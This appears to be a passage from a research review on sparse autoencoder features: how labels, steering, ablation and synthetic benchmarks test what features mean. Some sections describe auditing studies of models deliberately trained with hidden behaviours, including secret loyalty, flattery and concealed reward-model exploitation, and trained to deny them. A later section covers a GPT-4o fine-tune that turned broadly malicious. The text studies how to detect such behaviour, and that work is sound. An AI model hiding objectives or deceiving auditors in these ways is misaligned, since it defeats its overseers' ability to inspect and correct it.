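Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with it. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when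 they looked relevant to the concept.

A feature's role may depend on its layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) inferred features' roles from the weights alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers tended to respond to particular input tokens, and features in late layers tended to promote particular output tokens. The split was less clear in two Gemma 2 models, probably because they use the same weights to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

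Liu and Deng then ablated features whose weights predicted an effect on a cluster of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They paired each with a feature that fired at the same position and had a similar size but no such cluster. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the selected feature changed the logit of its main token more than removing its partner did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. This is good evidence that such a feature influences a specific word, but it does not establish that the feature represents coldness in any wider sense.

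### Do discovery scores predict effects?

Someone looking for a "deception" feature usually ranks the features in the dictionary by how closely their activation correlates with deception, then steers or ablates the top few. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such rankings find the features with the largest effects on the output.

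In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 features associated with tasks of this kind. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but the general pattern was similar.

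A number in an activation can predict a model's output perfectly without affecting it. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal and the model's output copies the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but raising that number by 1 leaves the output unchanged, when the probe would predict a rise of 1. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two numbers are always equal unless someone edits one of them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observed activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction in which it never varied.

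The model's own weights supply the missing information. For a small edit $\Delta$ to the activation $h$, the expected effect on an output $F$ is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation, and computing it takes one backward pass. Guo and colleagues tested how well the gradient and a probe predict the effect of ablating a feature, using four model-SAE pairs. When ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 percent.

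The probe scored worse than guessing because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for the many features that fired only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over the whole text avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects. The team separately compared how often each method ranked the candidate with the largest steering effect first. The gradient did so in 16 of 28 cases, the discovery method in 3 and the size of the probe's weight in 1.

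Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and when the team steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, most of the predictions were off by more than half. Gradients must also be taken of the output that the experiment measures. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three standard attribution methods to a sentiment probe on GPT-2 Small's features. The methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of the features' measured steering effects. Much of this gap is probably because the methods explained the probe's output, while the experiment measured the model's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that affect the model's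 output.

Discovery scores are still useful for narrowing millions of features down to a list of candidates. Huang and colleagues' best neurons were the ones that fired on the right words. But researchers need to run an intervention test before they describe the top candidate as the feature behind a behaviour.

### Changing the answer by an unused route

A successful intervention can still mislead researchers about how the model works. The toy example with three numbers, in which an edit changed the output through a normally silent entry, comes from an argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). Two coordinates are enough to show the geometry.

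Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the model uses it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 on all normal inputs. The model gets the information it uses about the concept from somewhere else. Input A, with the concept, has the activation (1, 0), and input B, without it, has (−1, 0).

A researcher now swaps the component along the sum of the two coordinates, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The components of A and B along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

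$$h_B + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the concept were present. The direction $v$ passes two tests: it tracks the concept, and swapping it changes the answer. But the model never used this route before the edit. Swapping either coordinate alone would have exposed the problem, because neither swap changes the output. Swapping the first moves B to (1, 0), but the model doesn't use the first coordinate. Swapping the second leaves B unchanged.

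Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They had the model finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model correctly supplies "Mary", partly by using the order of the names. The team searched for directions that would make the model prefer the wrong name when swapped between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They scored each swap by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100 percent means the swap removed the preference, and a higher score means the swap reversed it.

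| What the team swapped | One middle layer's neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The best direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the neurons appears to carry nearly half the signal, but swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, which is strange if the layer carries the order of the names. The layer has 3,072 neurons and passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When the team removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under a similar test.

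The same numbers could also mean that the layer contains two real signals about the order of the names, which normally cancel out, and that the swap altered one so that they no longer did. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such a pair of signals would have to exist in every similar layer between two parts of the model that exchange information.

They also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers change a small part of a model's weights to replace a stored fact. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. This would be explained if the edit activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

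SAE features are probably less prone to this error than directions found by searching for an effect. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and pointing a feature toward a coordinate that is always zero would not improve the reconstruction. Extreme steering can reintroduce the error, because steering at a strength that never occurs naturally may activate parts of the model that the feature does not normally affect.

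### When another pathway compensates

A feature can contribute to the output even if ablating it changes nothing. For example, if two pathways carry the same information and the output follows whichever is stronger, the answer is lost only when both are removed.

Language models do behave somewhat like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers, which move information between tokens, and found that another layer compensated. They also found late layers that normally suppress the model's most likely next token. If these layers suppress that token less after an ablation has weakened it, they offset part of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar finding from the task with Mary and John. When researchers removed the components that copy the right name, a backup component became active and others that suppress the name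 grew weaker.

Some compensation happens without a backup component. Before later parts of the model read an activation, LayerNorm rescales it to a roughly fixed size. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), where the first number measures support for the right answer, and one component contributed (1, 3) of it. The activation has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first number to 0.8. Without the component, the activation is (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). Removing a component that supported the right answer has therefore raised that answer's score from 0.8 to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this kind of reversal in Pythia-160M, where setting a helpful component to zero could shift the model's output further towards the right answer.

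If an SAE dictionary has split "deception" into several features, ablating one of them will understate how much the model relies on the concept. A researcher can ablate the whole group, or remove the suspected backups first and then test whether ablating the feature changes the output. Without one of these tests, a null result shows only that this one feature was not necessary for the model's output on those texts.

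### Claims an intervention can support

Of the four claims a label can imply, intervention most directly supports the claim of influence. If steering a "deception" feature makes the model lie more often than matched controls do, the feature influences lying at that strength and on those prompts. Steering a feature for fiction or role-play could have the same effect, so justifying the name also requires testing a prediction that distinguishes deception from these alternatives. For example, steering a role-play feature should also make the model adopt a character on prompts that give it no reason to lie.

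Showing that the model uses a feature to lie requires evidence from its normal operation. A researcher can find prompts on which the model lies without steering, check that the feature fires there, and ablate it. If the model then tells the truth and its other answers stay the same, it was probably using the feature to lie. Swapping activations between natural inputs helps for the same reason, if the effect survives the removal of any disconnected part. The Dallas experiments come close to this standard because they also checked the intermediate steps, although their edits went beyond natural strengths.

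Interventions give little evidence about the firing claim. The feature that promotes "war" would pass a steering test under that label, yet it fires mainly on business news. A swap gives somewhat more evidence, but only about the inputs tested, because the inserted value has to carry the right information about the input it came from. Interventions cannot test the origin claim, because editing a trained model would have the same effect whichever training examples had produced the feature.

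## Systems where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model, so a method that finds the wrong ones can go unnoticed. Researchers get around this by building systems whose contents they know and running the same methods on them. They have done this with artificial activations, models trained on board games, and language models deliberately trained to misbehave.

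### Artificial activations

The simplest version does without a language model. Researchers choose a set of directions $f_i$ and add up a few at a time to make artificial activations:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. An SAE trains on the sums alone. The researchers then compare its directions $d_j$ with the true ones, and count a true feature as recovered if the closest match exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

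$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j) \ge \tau \,\right\}$$

Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. When all features were equally common, TopK, the design that keeps the $k$ strongest features on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200.

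The team then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in real models. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained a similar share of the variance, but we can't tell from that how many of the model's features they recovered. It may be far more than 9 percent.

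An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering the true features. Suppose two perpendicular features, "deception" and "crime", always fire together at strength 1, giving the activation (1, 1). A single SAE feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs this activation perfectly, but its cosine similarity with each true feature is 0.71. If recovery requires a similarity of at least 0.8, the SAE has recovered neither feature.

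Recovery also depends on settings that researchers have to guess. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. Presumably the higher limit let the SAE combine several wrong directions instead of using one correct direction.

The same experiment tested Group Bias Adaptation, a method from Chen, Sheen and colleagues' *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025). The method sorts the SAE's features into groups, assigns each group a target firing frequency, and adjusts the features' thresholds during training to meet it. It recovered all 128 features when the target frequencies covered the true ones, but about 5 (3.9 percent) when the target frequencies were wrong.

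### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a standard test with more of the complications expected in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most belong to trees in which a child feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent never fire together. The SAEs have 4,096 features, because a real SAE is probably also smaller than the set of concepts in its model.

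The benchmark checks when features fire as well as where they point. It matches each SAE feature to the closest true one and computes an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

The best SAE design scored about 0.88. If precision and sensitivity were equal, about 12 percent of a typical feature's firings would be wrong, and the feature would miss about 12 percent of the cases where it should fire. Probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information. The comparison also favors the SAEs, because their average leaves out true features that no SAE feature matched.

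Matching Pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, did poorly at recovering the true features. It picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between features.

The two synthetic tests disagree about which design is best. The Matryoshka SAE did best in SynthSAEBench but was among the designs that recovered 7 to 9 percent in Korznikov and colleagues' test. It trains nested dictionaries so that the earliest features must reconstruct the activation on their own. One likely reason for the disagreement is crowding, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.10 in 100 dimensions and 0.04 in 768. But the tests also differ in hierarchy, dictionary size and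 scoring. A ranking from either test may not hold for a real model, since nobody knows how crowded a real model's features are.

### Do the usual scores track the truth?

Artificial activations also make it possible to test the scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and built artificial versions of three standard benchmarks:

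- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few SAE features.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.
- Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then measures how far removing the features for the unwanted concept corrects the bias.

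Chanin then computed the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. A good score should have a correlation near 1.

| Score | Features used or removed | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |
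| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the most dependable of the three, but it does not distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 99 percent on single concepts, even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal is closest to the problem of separating a concept from its correlates, but it did not rank a perfect SAE first. Chanin included an SAE with the true directions and the true strengths, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it at the standard setting of 10 features.

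The table omits label scores because the artificial features are random directions with no meaning for a label to describe, so the most widely used evidence for labels has not had this check. Chanin found that label scores are repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Schulz and Fallows came closer to testing labels with an artificial mammal feature, for which "animal" did almost as well as the right word.

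### Othello and chess

Board games make it possible to study a trained model where the right answer is known. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello for this purpose because it has simple rules but too many possible games to memorise. The model receives only lists of moves, so it has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. A researcher can compute the true board at every step.

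Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on an Othello model and over 500 on a chess model. The Othello model had learned from 20 million random games, and the chess model from 16 million games between people. Their answer key had one property for each type of piece on each square, 128 in Othello and 768 in chess.

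They used two measures. Coverage finds the single SAE feature that best detects each property $g$ in the list $G$, and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\; F_1\left(f_i > t\, f_i^{\max};\; g\right)$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation and $t$ is the fraction of it that counts as firing. Board reconstruction lets features work together. The team used 1,000 games to find features that were at least 95 percent precise for some property. In 1,000 new games, they predicted that a property was present whenever one of its features fired, then scored the whole predicted board. These are the best results:

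| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes trained on the answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Board reconstruction clearly separates trained networks from random ones, unlike label scores in language models. Coverage separates them less well in Othello, probably because the squares already played provide a good deal of information about where the discs are, even in a random network.

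A coverage of 0.48 means that the best single feature for a property is usually a mediocre detector of it, not that the SAE found 48 percent of the properties. A feature that is 95 percent precise but fires on only a third of the relevant boards gets an F1 of 0.49. If it were labeled "knight on f3", the label would be right nearly every time the feature fired, but the feature would miss most of the boards with a knight there. The much higher reconstruction scores suggest that many features are like this, each responding to a piece only in certain arrangements, and that together they cover most of the board.

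The model represents almost the whole board in a form that a probe can read, but the chess SAEs did not capture all of it, even when many features were combined.

Some of the features the team found were more abstract than the presence of a piece on a square. One fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Many others tracked uninteresting surface properties such as particular tokens.

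An answer key can be exact and still describe the board in different terms from the model's. The chess models tend to represent "my king" and "the opponent's king" rather than the white king and the black king. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only positions in which white was about to move, where the two descriptions coincide. In those positions, a feature gets the same score whether it is labeled "white knight on f3" or "my knight on f3", although the second is probably the better label. Testing positions with black to move would distinguish the two.

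### Models with a planted behaviour

Language models with planted behaviours are closer to the cases that worry safety researchers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations and in the other half with documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess to it.

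An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a target model and use one extra tool. In each run it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. That tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it had no access to the target's internals.

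The SAE tool gave the investigator labeled features that fired on 50 general prompts, but it helped little with any group of models. This is weak evidence against the labels, because the team also found that investigators often failed to use good evidence. They overlooked tools, could not separate signal from noise, or did not form a hypothesis from what they saw. The prompts may also never have triggered the behaviour.

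Results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. A document that names a behaviour probably leaves a clearer trace in the model than examples of the behaviour do.

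Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a more elaborate case, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had built for an earlier audit. Its hidden objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from artificial documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

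The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the odd behaviours, not just list them. Its report had to show that the model had learned of these preferences as documented flaws in reward models. Depending on the run, the investigator could talk to the model, search the training data, look up SAE features, or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

Success in earlier audits of this model depended heavily on the SAE's training data. Investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the fictional documents and failed with one trained on a corpus without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first SAE may have served as a search engine for incriminating data. In their test, they trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text only. This SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model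 bias.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that investigators using the NLA without training data found the cause in 12 percent of runs. With conversation or SAE tools, they almost never found it. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and read descriptions that attributed this to known biases of reward models.

The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and so had also learned from the fictional documents. When given an activation about chocolate, it could have produced the phrase "reward model biases" from its own weights. This makes no difference to an auditor who only wants to find the cause, but it weakens the claim that the activation itself carried that meaning. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary copy of Haiku would help show whether the phrase came from the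 activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

Direct access to the right data was still very effective. Investigators who could search only the first-stage corpus often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA then added nothing. Investigators who could search all the training data did worse. They tended to look in the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to originate, and the NLA did help them.

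### What carries over to natural models

Failures on a synthetic benchmark carry over to real models better than successes do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because it guarantees what SAEs assume, that every concept is a linear direction. An SAE design that can't recover concepts under those conditions is unlikely to recover them in a real model. They also acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations between them, so a real model could be easier in some respects.

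Success can depend on assuming that features rarely fire together, which excludes the hardest problem, telling apart concepts that often occur together. Chen and colleagues need this assumption to prove that the true features can be identified from the activations. The share of one feature's firings that coincide with another's has to be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For the 4,096 features in one of their experiments, that limit is 1.6 percent. Causation and causal wording coincide much more often than that, and so do deception and the topics people lie about.

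The known concepts are also unusually clearly defined. A knight is either on f3 or not, but careful readers can disagree about whether a misleading half-truth is deception. If two judges agree on 85 percent of passages, a feature that matches one of them perfectly will match the other on only 85 percent, and a feature that tracks something else might score just as well. No one can compute an F1 score of 0.98 for "deception" until someone has settled the borderline cases.

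Reward-model bias is a more abstract concept than a chess piece, but the model learned about it from documents that named it and listed its symptoms. A model that picked up deception from scattered examples would probably be more like the AuditBench models trained on conversations, for which tools that read the model's internals hardly helped.

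## Finding the concept in the training data

The researchers who gave a model a hidden objective knew which training documents had produced it, but nobody knows which documents produced a feature that formed during ordinary training. To look for them, researchers count how often the concept occurs in the data, work out when in training the feature appeared, or read the documents that activate it most. These methods leave the training data unchanged, so they can show that a feature is correlated with a kind of text, but not that the text produced the feature.

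### Common concepts and rare ones

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get their own feature in an SAE's dictionary. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label identified that specific concept. They ran the test on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data.

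Concepts with common names almost always had a feature, and those with very rare names usually did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The chance of finding a feature passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Dictionary size | Live features | 50 percent chance of a feature at slightly under |
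|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 occurrence in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, over 80 times as many as the largest one had. The SAE would also need more training text, 100 billion tokens if learning a feature takes 100 occurrences of its concept.

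The team suggests that the pattern may be related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary used its $N$ live features for the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covered would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

The team counted how often each concept's name appeared. They chose concepts that one word expresses with little ambiguity, but the count for the metal lead still included other uses of the word "lead". The rule can't show whether a feature tracks a concept or only its name, because the test assumed that a concept is as common as its name.

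### The effect of the SAE's own data

Templeton and colleagues point out that their SAEs and Sonnet learned from very similar mixtures of text. A chemical element that was rare in Sonnet's training data was therefore also rare in the SAEs' training data. If an element has no feature in the dictionary, Sonnet may never have formed one, or the SAE may have seen too few examples to find it. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

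A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because an SAE can miss concepts the model knows. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent a concept by combining features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. "San Francisco" had one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, although all three dictionaries came from the same model.

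Researchers can isolate the effect of the SAE by training several on the same model, as Ghosh and colleagues did with different amounts of text. In one pair of matched features with moderately similar directions, the smaller run's label was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the larger run's was about mathematical expressions and code. If someone traced the first feature to medical documents, that explanation of its origin would not fit its closest counterpart. In another pair, with very similar directions, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs.

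Ghosh and colleagues also found that choosing activations as different from one another as possible, instead of at random, improved label scores in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. Better labels can therefore come from a less representative sample of what the model computes.

An SAE can use much of its dictionary to reconstruct the most common phrases in its training text. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features in an SAE for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstructed common single tokens, and almost 70 percent reconstructed common pairs. They hypothesise that such features reflect the statistics of the text more than anything interesting in the model. Short, common sequences dominate the training examples, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by memorising them.

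They then gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector $u_t$ for each possible token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = b + u_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The table supplies a standard activation for the current token, so the features only have to represent what the context adds. In these SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of features fired strongly on any single token. The SAEs also differed from the original in other ways, but they described the same language model. The number of features that look like word detectors therefore depends partly on how the SAE was built and trained.

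### Counting facts in the model's own data

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because it doesn't use an SAE. It examines factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, in two OLMo models and GPT-J. OLMo's developers published the training data in a form that lets researchers reconstruct the batches, and GPT-J was trained on The Pile.

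For each relation, they looked for one linear map from the model's activation on the subject, $s$, to the activation from which it predicts the answer, $o$:

$$o \approx Ws+b$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples, then tested the map by using it to edit activations. For example, they edited the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked, and they counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if it scored above 0.9.

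The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred, on average, about this many times:

| Model | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

The team checked eight snapshots of the OLMo models, taken after 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold by the earliest snapshot already had high scores. This makes the total length of training a less likely explanation, so it is better evidence that frequency matters than a single finished model could give. But the team didn't vary the frequencies, and common pairs may also appear in simpler sentences or more varied contexts, either of which could help a linear map form.

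A model can also answer correctly without the map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time, but the relation's causality score was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate how often terms occurred in the training data from the quality of the maps. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time. Their estimates for subject–object pairs were barely better than always guessing the average. Some object estimates were far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

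### What would count as deception?

Merullo and colleagues restricted the study to factual relations because these are much easier to count. "France" and "Paris" are fixed strings, so a computer can search for them. Deception has no such pair of words, and several different things could count as an occurrence:

| Text | Contains "lie" or a form of it | Describes deception | Is itself deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
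| He lied about the money. | yes | yes | no |
| She told the buyer that the car had never crashed. She had crashed it in March. | no | yes | no |
| A fake review: "I lost ten kilos in a week with this tea." | no | no | yes |
| Lie down for ten minutes. | yes | no | no |

A keyword search finds the first and last rows. Identifying the third requires facts outside the text, because an honest customer could have written a similar sentence.

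A classifier could do the counting, but its errors might be larger than the differences researchers need to measure. In natural text, the detector in the earlier base-rate example flagged nearly 21 times as many passages as were deceptive, while the thresholds for Merullo and colleagues' three models differ by only a factor of four. Researchers can't test whether a "deception" feature has a similar threshold until they can count deception more accurately. Even then, they would have to decide which column to count.

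### When features appear during training

If a feature is already present early in training, text the model was trained on only later can't have caused it to form. Researchers can check how early a feature appears in Pythia, because its developers released 154 snapshots from a training run of 143,000 steps.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that rebuilds the activations of several snapshots at once. For snapshot $t$,

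$$\hat{x}^{\,t}=b^{\,t}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\,t}$$

Each feature has one strength $f_i(x)$ shared by all snapshots and a separate direction $d_i^{\,t}$ for each snapshot $t$. The sparsity penalty shrinks the direction toward zero in snapshots where the feature is not useful, so the direction's length shows which snapshots contain the feature.

Across 32 training snapshots, some features existed before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence, or that depend on wider context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from the texts that activated them most strongly. More complex features tended to peak later, but the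 correlation was only 0.31.

This design is poorly suited to showing changes in a feature's meaning. If a detector for "because" gradually became a detector for causation, the crosscoder could not give it different firing patterns at different times. It might show one feature fading and another growing, or merge the two. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), however, compares pairs and triplets of snapshots and reports a general shift from features for particular tokens toward more abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

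In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE on each of seven training snapshots and matched features across snapshots by when they fired. They found about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, 73 percent of these features were present in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger. This early appearance is partly a result of how the study defined long-lasting features, which had to be stable in at least four of the six snapshots after the start. The study also counted a feature as alive only if it fired on at least 1 token in 200, which probably excludes features for concepts as specific as deception.

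About a third of the lasting features were weakly active before any training. This initial activity came from the random starting weights, so no document can explain all of their history. The features' firing patterns also settled much earlier than their directions. Replacing the lasting features' directions in the finished model with those from step 1,000 worsened its predictions about as much as removing the features. Early text may therefore have shaped what these features respond to, and later text may have shaped how they affect the output.

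The whole idea of a single moment of learning may be wrong. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, at 19 Pythia snapshots. They then measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along each probe's directions. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation and $U$ contains the $k$ probe directions, out of $d$ dimensions, the measure is

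$$\log_2\frac{\sum\lVert U^\top g\rVert^2\,/\,\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}{k/d}$$

The measure is 0 when the probe directions receive the same share of the gradient as random directions would, and 1 when they receive twice that share. The team subtracted the value for a probe trained on random labels, to remove the effect of memorising words. The measure first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. For some concepts it rose again later, which suggests the model may learn them in stages or need continual reinforcement.

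Knowing when a feature first appeared during training narrows the search for its source by time more than by content. If the training text is shuffled, even the first 1 percent contains stories, arguments, advertisements and code. A "causation" feature that appeared by step 1,000 could have come from the word "because", from descriptions of accidents, or from both.

### Documents that activate a "toxic persona"

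Reading the documents that activate a feature is more direct. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, before it was trained as an assistant. Using 44 prompts, they found the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered with each. Feature 10 was the most effective at making the original model misaligned. The documents that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

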